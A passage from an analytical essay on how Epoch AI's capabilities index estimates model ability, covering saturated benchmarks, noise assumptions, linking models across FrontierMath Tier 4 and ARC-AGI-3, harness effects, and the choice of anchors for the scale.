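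Perfect scores on easy benchmarks can lower the estimate for a very strong model. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 170, with the same slope and noise as before. That result alone implies an ability of 170. Adding ten perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-like benchmark lowers the estimate to about 168. The effect may be smaller in the full fit, which also adjusts slopes, difficulties and noise. A score stuck at 97% because of wrong answer keys would lower the estimate more than a perfect score does.

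Epoch could avoid the problem by treating 100% as "at least 99.9%", so that very high abilities would no longer count as a poor fit. It could also use the number of items passed, as in the 20-item example, but Ho and colleagues point out that results for individual questions are not available for many benchmarks.

### Four scores between 10% and 90%

Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. It keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including those near 0 or 1. The older rule required four results, but four perfect scores would have been enough.

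A model that saturates every benchmark therefore gets no score. That is more honest than printing 166.5, but it means the chart can omit the strongest model. Suppose a model has taken all 41 benchmarks and scored above 90% on 37 of them and between 10% and 90% on the other four. It appears in the index. If its successor gets the same scores except for an improvement from 89% to 91% on one of those four, the successor does not appear.

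How long a benchmark can help models to qualify depends on its slope as well as its difficulty. The predicted score reaches 90% at an ability of

D + ln(9) / α

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. For ARC-AGI this is 155.9, and for WeirdML 172.9, although both have the same difficulty. If the two are equally noisy, ARC-AGI provides almost seven times as much information as WeirdML about a model at 145.4, while at 165 WeirdML provides about 30% more than ARC-AGI.

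Fable 5 is already close to the limit on some hard tests. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the model scored 87% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest. Both scores are within the range, but a few more correct answers would put them above it. The two scores are also less independent than the rule implies. Ho and colleagues gave Tier 4 its own difficulty, and if Epoch still counts it separately, FrontierMath alone can supply two of the four scores a model needs.

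### Two assumptions about noise

A model that qualifies may still have a very uncertain score. Near the ceiling, a small error in a benchmark result becomes a large error in ability. When the predicted score is μ, the curve rises by αμ(1 − μ) for each point of ability, so an error of s in the score corresponds to an ability error of about

s / (αμ(1 − μ))

The size of this error depends on whether the noise s is the same at every score, as ordinary least squares assumes. Under that assumption, a curve fitted to Epoch's public data gives an ability of 161.6 ± 0.75 for a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and 176 ± 4 for a score of 95%. The distance between these abilities implies a slope of ln(19)/14.4, or about 0.204, and the ±0.75 then implies noise of about 3.8 percentage points. The error in ability grows because μ(1 − μ) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, a factor of 5.3.

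Epoch's current method assumes instead that the noise shrinks towards both ends:

s = 2σ √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ is the benchmark's noise at a predicted score of 50%, which Epoch estimates separately for each benchmark. Dividing by αμ(1 − μ) gives an ability error of

2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

Between 50% and 95%, the square root falls from 0.5 to 0.218, so the error grows only by a factor of 2.3, from the same ±0.75 to ±1.7.

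| Score | Ability on this curve | Error with constant noise | Error with shrinking noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 161.6 | ±0.75 | ±0.75 |
| 80% | 168.4 | ±1.2 | ±0.9 |
| 90% | 172.3 | ±2.1 | ±1.3 |
| 95% | 176.0 | ±4.0 | ±1.7 |
| 99% | 184.1 | ±19 | ±3.8 |

The symmetrical error bars are an approximation, and with constant noise they become misleading near a benchmark's ceiling. At an observed score of 95%, moving the predicted score down by one standard deviation (3.8 points) lowers the ability to 173, but moving it up by the same amount raises the ability to 183. Moving the predicted score up by two standard deviations would take it past 100%, so at that level a score of 95%, like a perfect score, sets no upper bound on ability.

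Chance alone would make the noise shrink as scores approach the ceiling. On a test of n equally hard questions, the score has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/n), which is the same formula with n = 1/(4σ²). Noise of 3.8 points at the midpoint corresponds to about 170 questions. With 50 questions, the noise would be 7.1 points, and all the errors in the table would nearly double.

Epoch could test the two assumptions against its own data because they make different predictions. If noise is constant, scores should scatter around the curve as widely at 95% as at 50%, whereas Epoch's formula implies a standard deviation only 44% as large at 95%. About ten scores in each region would usually be enough to detect this difference, though an analyst might have to pool several benchmarks to get them. Scores tend to scatter less near the ends of the range, which favours Epoch's assumption. Running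 the same model repeatedly would isolate chance error better, but it would miss variation from different prompts, different software around the model or training that favours one type of task.

Neither assumption accounts for faulty questions. If 5% of the answer keys were wrong, the Tier 4 curve would place every sufficiently able model near 176. Epoch's formula would then give the more misleading error bar, because its bar would be narrower even though the estimate is only a lower bound.

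The calculation also assumes that the curve's slope and difficulty are known exactly. A 10% error in the slope does not change the ability estimate at a score of 50%, where ability equals difficulty, but shifts it by about 1.4 points at 95%. An error in the difficulty shifts both estimates by the same amount.

A change in the questions can affect an ability estimate more than either kind of noise. The Decoder reports a score of 88% for Fable 5 on version 2 of Tier 4. On the curve used here, that would correspond to an ability of 171.3, almost nine points above the model's score in the September index. GPT-5.5's result of about 75% on the same version would correspond to 167.0, compared with 158.7 in the index. Both estimates are too high by a similar amount, most likely because the curve describes an earlier and effectively harder set of problems. Estimating ability from a single benchmark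 requires a curve and a score for the same version.

### Wider intervals at the top of the index

Combining many benchmarks makes the index less dependent on any one curve, but its uncertainty still grows at the top of the scale. Epoch AI published 90% intervals for the index data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Score | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 |
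| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

Part of the widening comes from the way Epoch sets the scale. It converts each model's raw ability c into an index score by the formula

score = 130 + 20 × (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

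where c₁ is the raw ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and c₂ that of GPT-5. These two models have no interval, because Epoch fixes their scores. Any error in the gap between them stretches or compresses the whole scale instead. A stretch of 10% adds about 1.2 points to Fable 5's score, since it lies 12.5 points above GPT-5, but hardly moves GPT-5.1.

The table gives some idea of how uncertain the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B all lie within about a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their intervals run from 124 or 125 to about 131. Since all three intervals extend much further down than up, the most likely source of the uncertainty is the position of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If its raw ability were four points higher, the gap to GPT-5 would be 16 instead of 20, and rescaling the gap to 20 would increase all distances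 by a quarter. The August GPT-4o would then fall to 123.8, and Fable 5 would rise to 165.6, almost exactly the top of its interval.

This rough calculation does not fully explain the lower end of Fable 5's interval, which is 159.3. The neighbours' intervals allow Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be about 1.7 points lower, which would lower Fable 5 only to 161.5. The remaining uncertainty must come from elsewhere, probably from the scarcity of hard benchmarks.

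Distance from GPT-5 can't fully explain how wide the intervals are. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex are almost equally far above it, but the Codex interval is 60% wider, presumably because the two models have results on different sets of benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a more extreme case. Its score of 143.8 lies between those of the two fixed models, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped the table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with a score of 154.0 and an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. By September 2026, several newer models had passed it, and its score was 153.1, with an interval from 151.3 to 155.1. The interval had narrowed from 6.8 points to 3.8, mostly because its upper end fell, while the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had changed by less than a point. New results on hard benchmarks would narrow the interval in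 this way, because they give more evidence of what Gemini 3 Pro can't do. Changes in Epoch's method over the same period may also have contributed.

The two sources of uncertainty affect rankings differently. Stretching the scale moves Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro by nearly the same amount, so it hardly affects the 0.8-point gap between them. Scarce or uneven benchmark results can change their order. Their intervals overlap almost completely, but this alone does not show whether the difference is reliable, because the intervals also include error that the two models share. Epoch could settle this by calculating the difference between the two models' scores in each bootstrap sample and reporting an interval for that difference.

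### Published scores after refits

The index's top scores rose during 2026 as Epoch refitted it. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* gives the model's score shortly after its April release. In June, when Fable 5 entered the index at 161, ProPakistani reported 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the September data, Fable 5 had 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7.

Since June the two models had each gained about 1.5 points, and Fable 5's lead had stayed close to one point. Stretching the scale above GPT-5 would produce this pattern, but new benchmark results could also have produced it. The frontier of the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a revision of 1.5 points equals five to six weeks of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro's total rise of 2.7 points since April equals about ten weeks.

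Some changes occurred because Epoch changed what it scores. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, different reasoning settings of a model had separate entries, and GPT-5 nano scored 138.8 at its high setting. The September table has one entry for GPT-5 nano, at 141.1. According to AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, Epoch switched in March 2026 to using each model's best result across all settings. This makes models easier to compare, but it also favours those that Epoch has tested in more settings, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

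Epoch has published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Its page on the model from that month gives 167. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. A refit or rounding could explain the one-point difference. The gap between Astra's 166 and Fable 5's launch score of 161 should not be read as five points of progress, because Fable 5's score has since been revised. With its September score, the gap is 3.5 points, and only a comparison within a single refit would remove the effect of revisions.

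Lee also breaks Astra's score down by subject. Its mathematics results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 170, and its software engineering results match a score of 164. Fable 5.1 reaches 167 in software engineering, so the order of the two models depends on the subject. The six-point gap between Astra's subject scores is about as wide as a full 90% interval at the top of the September table. Because of this gap, Astra's general score is sensitive to which benchmarks saturate first. If hard mathematics tests reach their ceiling before software tests do, the software tests will influence the general score more, and Astra's score could fall relative to Fable 5.1's without any change in either model.

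The most recent leaders on the index are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi describes as level in his newsletter *AI #195* (19 November 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The best models evidently still fall short on some tasks, but to extend the index, Epoch needs benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1 and enough linking models to connect them to the old ones.

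## FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3: new benchmarks linked through the newest models

Nearly every existing model scores close to zero on a new benchmark hard enough to extend an ability scale. The best initial score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the research-level part of Epoch's mathematics benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, it was 0.50% in March 2026. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and, with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Only a few recent models scored between these extremes, and each benchmark's position on an ability scale depends on those models.

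### Benchmarks that older models fail completely

A score of zero gives a lower bound on a benchmark's difficulty but no upper bound, the reverse of a perfect score. The lower bound is also loose. A model with a 7% chance of solving each problem would fail all 41 scored problems in the current version of Tier 4 about one time in twenty. If a model with an ability of 150 fails them all, the benchmark's difficulty is probably above 163 if its slope is 0.2, but could be as low as 155 if the slope is 0.5. Zeros from weaker models add no information, because a benchmark too hard for a model at 150 is also too hard for one at 140.

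Zeros are even less informative about the slope, which Ho and colleagues interpret, for a whole benchmark, as a measure of how widely its tasks are spread in difficulty. The slope is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that starts to solve them will soon solve nearly all of them. It is shallower when some tasks are much harder than others, but models could score zero on either kind of benchmark.

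Analysts therefore need at least two models, and preferably many more, that differ in ability and have solved some of the tasks. In the 2025 data, the fitted curves accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and for 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. A new, very hard benchmark may have only two or three results above the floor.

### An invented link through two models

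Suppose two models have taken a new benchmark (the numbers here are invented). The stronger model has an ability of 161 and scores 12%, and the weaker one scores 5%. A later model scores 80%, and the analyst wants to know its ability.

The calculation is easiest in log-odds, because they turn the response curve into a straight line. For a score s, with slope α, ability θ and difficulty D,

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(θ − D)

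Scores of 5%, 12% and 80% correspond to log-odds of −2.94, −1.99 and 1.39. The log-odds rise by 0.95 between the two linking models. If the weaker model is at 158, the stronger model, at 161, is 3 points higher, so the slope is 0.95/3, or about 0.317 per point. The benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which the log-odds reach zero, which is 1.99/0.317 = 6.3 points above the stronger model, at 167.3. The later model's log-odds are 3.38 above the stronger model's, so its ability is 3.38/0.317, or nearly 11 points, higher, at about 172.

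The table repeats the calculation for two other positions of the weaker model.

| Ability of the weaker model | Slope | Difficulty of the benchmark | Ability of the later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159.5 | 0.63 | 164.1 | 166 |
| 158 | 0.32 | 167.3 | 172 |
| 156 | 0.19 | 171.5 | 179 |

The later model's result is the same in every row, but its estimated ability changes by 13 points, almost a year of progress at the index's recent rate, because the weaker linking model's estimate changes by 3.5. All three curves pass exactly through both linking scores, so the analyst can't choose between them by how well they fit. An uncertainty of 3.5 points is realistic, since the strongest models in Epoch's September index have wider 90% intervals than that, although they share part of the error.

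Luck on a single problem can distort the estimate as much. On a benchmark of 41 problems, 12% means five correct answers and 5% means two. With the weaker model fixed at 158, a change of one in its number of correct answers would move the later model from 171 to either 167 or 179. Differences of one answer are ordinary. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each time, but only four problems were solved in both.

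Ho and colleagues concede that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. The example suggests one reason the estimates tend to err upward. If the weaker model had answered one fewer question correctly, the estimated difficulty would be 2.5 points lower, but with one more correct answer it would be 4.6 points higher. If both errors are about equally likely, the average estimate is too high. Later models that do well on such a benchmark may then get ability estimates that are too high until a refit lowers the benchmark's difficulty.

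A link can also predict scores that are too high. When GPT-5 nano scored 8% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and GPT-5 mini scored 19%, Epoch AI gave them index scores of 138.8 and 142.0. A link through these two models alone puts the benchmark's difficulty at about 146.6 and predicts a score of 96% for a model at 156.5, GPT-5.4's position in the September index. The more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Faulty problems lowered scores and probably explain much of the gap between the predicted and actual scores.

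A third linking model would help the analyst choose between the three curves in the table. If its ability were 164, the curves would predict scores of 48%, 26% and 19%. Its result would clearly separate the first curve from the others, but it would separate the second from the third less well, since they differ by only about three correct answers on 41 problems. The analyst could also test for the first time whether log-odds rise in a straight line with ability, as the curves assume, because three points need not lie on a line.

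A set of medium-hard items would instead reduce the uncertainty about the linking models' abilities. If the set has a difficulty of 159.5 and a slope of 0.2, the stronger model should score 57% on it. The weaker one should score 50%, 43% or 33%, depending on which row of the table is correct. With 400 questions, each score would have a random error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the set could distinguish the three cases fairly well. A model at 150 would still score 13%, so older models could help calibrate these items.

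Neither remedy removes the effect of a model's specialities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. If one of two linking models has such a speciality, the analyst will mistake it for part of the slope.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 before and after its correction

The hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may use up to one million tokens, the units of text that language models process, to reason and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct.

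The table combines results on the old and corrected versions. The first and last figures come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Old | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Old | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Old | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Old | 38% |
| Best by May 2026 | Old | 48% |
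| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

Much of the apparent jump in the middle of the table came from changes to the questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. On 12 June, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Two of these are public and normally don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means that Astra solved 40 of the other 41. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

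Faulty problems lower the strongest models' scores and hardly affect the rest, as an earlier repair shows. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a grading fault in one Tier 4 problem and a mistake in the statement of another. Only GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2 had answered the first correctly. Epoch reran the second on every model that had scored above 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Weaker models would have failed both problems anyway. Such faults therefore make the curve look shallower and the benchmark look harder.

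Faulty problems may have raised Tier 4's recorded difficulty substantially. The old version had 48 private problems, and Epoch later corrected or removed 19 Tier 4 problems. If all 19 were private and correct answers to them were always marked wrong, the maximum possible score was 29 out of 48, or 60%. To score 50%, a model would need to solve 24 of the 29 sound problems, or 83%. The recorded difficulty would then be the ability at which models pass 83% of the sound problems instead of half.

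The corrected results allow a rough check. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had index scores of 158.7 and 162.5 in September, and solved about 75% and 88% of the corrected problems. A link through these two models gives a slope of about 0.235 and a difficulty of about 154, and its curve reaches a pass rate of 83% at an ability of 160.7. The curve for the old version gave a difficulty of 161.6, so the faulty problems could explain nearly all of the gap between the two difficulties. The close match between 160.7 and 161.6 is partly luck, since some of the nineteen errors may have been harmless and the index scores probably already include Tier 4 results.

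The same link predicts that Astra, with an index score of 166, would score about 94%, or 38 or 39 of the 41 problems. Astra solved 40. This link worked far better than the one through GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini because the models used for it had already solved most of the problems and Epoch had removed the errors it had found.

Faulty problems can also be mistaken for a limit on what models can do. Before the audit, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the easier tiers of FrontierMath 32 times. Together the runs solved 46% of the problems, including only one that no other run in Epoch's collection had solved. Some of the unsolved problems were beyond current models, but the audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers.

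Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch's summary that scores rose after the corrections while rankings stayed broadly similar. A change that moves a benchmark by seven or eight points on the ability scale can leave rankings intact, but it distorts the scale unless its builders treat the old and corrected versions as two benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope.

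OpenAI's access to the benchmark is another reason to doubt its models as links. The company funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 old Tier 4 problems with their solutions, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those 28, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch held back. Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant. The gap still shows how much the choice of problems can matter in a small set, since with a slope of 0.235, scores of 25% and 55% are 5.5 points of ability apart.

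### A short period of informative scores

Models with abilities from about 145 to 163 score between 10% and 90% on the corrected Tier 4, which has a difficulty of 154 and a slope of 0.235. Epoch AI places Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, at 144.6, and the leading models passed 163 in September 2026. The frontier therefore took about a year and a half to cross this range.

Epoch could use only part of that time. Tier 4 did not exist for the first few months, and its best score at launch was only about 5%. Faulty problems distorted the results for most of the following year. Epoch's corrected version was useful for measuring the strongest model for only twelve weeks after its release, until OpenAI began rolling out a model that solved almost all of it.

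Tier 4's value for linking lasts longer because GPT-5.5's score on this version will stay at about 75%, and Epoch can run other models of similar strength for as long as developers keep them available. Tier 4 can therefore remain a good link to easier benchmarks, but connecting it to a harder one requires a new linking model.

Epoch's next mathematics benchmark is not yet linked to Tier 4. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Five AIs attempted the problems with a budget of $300 per problem, and Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). Astra can't link the two benchmarks because its score is too high to be informative on Tier 4 and too low on the Erdős problems.

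The two benchmarks may be too far apart for any single model to link them. A model can score at most 90% on the easier benchmark and at least 10% on the harder one only if

D₂ − D₁ ≤ ln(9)/α₁ + ln(9)/α₂

where D₁ and α₁ belong to the easier benchmark and D₂ and α₂ to the harder one. If the Erdős problems had the same slope as Tier 4, 0.235, the largest gap that one model could bridge would be about 19 points. Astra's two scores would imply a gap of 31. The slope of the Erdős benchmark is a guess, but with these figures Epoch would need another benchmark in between. Bloom chose the 68 problems from 652 open ones for their mathematical interest and difficulty, and some of the other 584 might be easy enough to fill the gap.

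Including only open problems also makes the benchmark look harder for current models, because it leaves out those AI has already solved. Epoch AI cites Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. If Bloom had included them, AI systems together would have solved 5 to 7 of 71 to 73 problems, or 7% to 10%, instead of 3%.

Lean removes one source of error, since there is no stored answer that could be wrong, but a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean is still possible. The highest attainable score is also a new uncertainty, because nobody knows whether all 68 conjectures have proofs or disproofs that anyone can find.

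### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to discover the rules and goal of each game by playing it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, and a model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

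Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for the first few months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.16% in July 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of results because the foundation had run the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it has and what it remembers.

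| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model must write down any information it will need later. The Provider Adapter also carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's lowest score with the adapter is 34 points above its highest score in the Standard harness.

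OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

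According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its setup by arguing that a common approach without provider-specific settings allows fair comparisons. The foundation now publishes results from both the Standard harness and the adapter. The harness is better for comparing models from different developers, while the adapter is closer to the product OpenAI's customers use. Linking requires that all the models take the test under the same conditions.

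Linking the benchmark through two models shows what happens if they haven't. Opus 5 has an index score of 161.6 and scores 30.16% in the Standard harness, and Astra has an index score of 166. The next table gives the benchmark's slope and difficulty for each of three Astra scores. The last column gives the resulting index score for a new model that scores 80% in the Standard harness.

| Astra's score | Slope | Difficulty | Points of ability from 10% to 90% | Ability of a new model at 80% |
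|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.7% (Standard) | 0.31 | 164.3 | 14.2 | 168.8 |
| 98.6% (Adapter, max) | 1.16 | 162.3 | 3.8 | 163.5 |
| 99.9% (Adapter, high) | 1.76 | 162.1 | 2.5 | 162.9 |

With consistent scores, the new model comes out almost three points above Astra, as it should after beating Astra by 17 percentage points in the same harness. If the analyst uses either adapter score for Astra, the new model comes out below Astra. The mixed link also makes the benchmark look much steeper, with models going from 10% to 90% within about two months of normal progress instead of a year.

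Journalists made the same mistake when Astra appeared. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's official 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own coverage had repeated it. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%. Using 99.9% instead makes the improvement over Sol look three times as large in log-odds.

Analysts can avoid the problem by treating each harness as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty and slope. They would then need several models with informative scores in the Provider Adapter, and Astra can't be one of them because all six of its adapter scores are above 96%. Scores on the Standard harness can still rise, but part of its difficulty comes from its memory limits, so progress on it may partly reflect better note-taking.

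Even the consistent link fits the other results badly. Its curve predicts a score of 15% for GPT-5.5, which got 0.43%. Sol's index score is 162, about the same as Opus 5's, but Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.16%. A link through Sol and Opus 5 alone would have a negative slope, implying that more able models score lower. The harness may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. Differences in skill between the models are another possible explanation, and the two can't be separated using the published scores.

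FrontierMath scores have the same kind of uncertainty, but less of it. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page for Astra first gave Claude Fable 5.1 a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then 78%, and finally 83%. These percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, so they are probably Tier 4 results. The first two scores are three points of ability apart on the corrected curve. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run.

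ARC-AGI-3 action counts can still show improvement after models' scores approach 100%. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its score was 98.6%, so the scoring evidently gives little credit for beating the baseline by a wide margin. Action counts can only fall so far, because every level requires a minimum number of moves.

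## Which models or people fix the units of the scale

Links between benchmarks don't determine the zero or unit of an ability scale, so its builders have to fix both before they can publish a number. They can use an easy benchmark, two familiar models, or groups of people, or they can drop the common scale and set a new one for each version. This choice never changes the order of the models, but it does change how far ahead the leaders appear to be and how much their scores move when someone corrects old data.

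### One easy benchmark or two familiar models

Ho and colleagues anchor their scale to WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test, so one unit of ability is the gain that raises a WinoGrande score from 50% to 73%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has an ability of 2.65, which gives a predicted WinoGrande score of 93%, so the benchmark that defines the unit can hardly measure the strongest models. If WinoGrande's estimated slope were 10% steeper relative to the other benchmarks, every ability would be 10% larger. GPT-5's ability would be 2.92, and its lead over o3 would grow only from 0.14 to 0.15.

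The team also tried other benchmarks and a pair of models as anchors, and the estimates changed very little. Without a penalty in the fit, a new anchor could only shift and stretch the results. But their fit penalizes large values, and the anchor sets the zero from which size is measured, so changing it can also alter the results slightly in other ways.

Epoch AI fits its current index on a raw scale, where the benchmark difficulties sum to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. Adding a very hard benchmark would lower every model's raw ability, because the average benchmark would be harder. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 removes this effect from the published scores.

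An error in either anchor's position causes a larger error in a model's score the higher the model is on the scale. If the data place Claude 3.5 Sonnet too high, making the raw distance between the anchors 5% too short, all distances above GPT-5 come out about 5% too long. A model at 170 is then about 1 point too high, and one at 190 about 2 points. If the raw distance is 5% too short because GPT-5 is placed too low, the errors are about 2 and 3 points, because 170 and 190 are 40 and 60 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correctly placed anchor.

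An anchor also has to be an exact version of a model. In the 2025 fit by Ho and colleagues, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and the October version 1.97. If the June version is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, one unit of ability in that fit equals 24 index points. If the October version is set at 130 instead, one unit equals 29 points. A model half a unit above GPT-5 would therefore get 162 with the June anchor and 165 with the October one. A model's score also depends on how much it reasons. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, gives Claude Fable 5.1 between 58 and 66 on its own index, depending on which of five effort settings the model uses.

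### Groups of people

Few readers know what it means for a model to be 20 points better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make the scale easier to interpret by treating groups of people as additional models in Ho and colleagues' framework. The table shows each group's value on the scale and some of the scores it is based on.

| Group | Ability | Some of the evidence |
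|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowd workers, 34.5% on MMLU |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | One computer science PhD student, 40% on MATH |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | PhD-level scientists, 70% and 81% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Several teams together, 35% on FrontierMath |
| Top performer | 4.53 | A leading GeoBench player and a mathematics olympiad medallist, 90% each |

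GPT-5 scored 2.81 in the same fit, between an expert and a committee. However, most groups have only two to four scores. The top performer is a composite of two people who took different tests, one in recognising places from images and one in mathematics. The two results for domain experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, come from separate samples and differ by 0.63 in log-odds, or about three index points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2.

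The lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get this order, mostly tests that people find easy and models have found hard. With all 38 included, the average human scored above the domain expert. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests and done well, while the experts had taken hard science tests. Because the scale bases difficulty on where AI models fail, the common-sense scores looked more impressive than the science scores.

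The lab's later version has four axes, one for each skill, instead of a single axis. Each benchmark weights the four skills differently when calculating the expected score, and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The lowest expected score is what a test taker would get by guessing. The version includes nine groups of people as well as the models, and uses a Bayesian fit to estimate an interval for every ability. But scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark, and repeated runs of the fit at first produced different sets of axes.

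The lab therefore added two assumptions. A domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee must be at least as good as any one of its members. The lab also assumed that each new model in a family, such as the main GPT series, improves on the last, though strong evidence can override this. The axes then matched across all ten runs. The lab calls them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

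Four of the ten runs still gave the human groups different abilities from the other six. On the agentic axis, which covers long tasks such as programming, these four runs placed the human groups 2.71 units lower on average. That is more than eight times 0.33, the standard deviation below which the lab treats a model's ability as well estimated. The majority and minority solutions fit the scores equally well and give the frontier models nearly the same abilities. In the majority solution, models pass a committee of domain experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027, while in the minority solution they are about to pass every human group. The solutions also differ on whether models have already passed the average human in fluid intelligence. Across the comparisons, the choice of solution moves the dates when models pass human groups by months to years.

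*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the AI systems. This sample would anchor the scale much more firmly than one PhD student, but at a low level, because few of these adults could solve any FrontierMath problem.

### Shares of the world population

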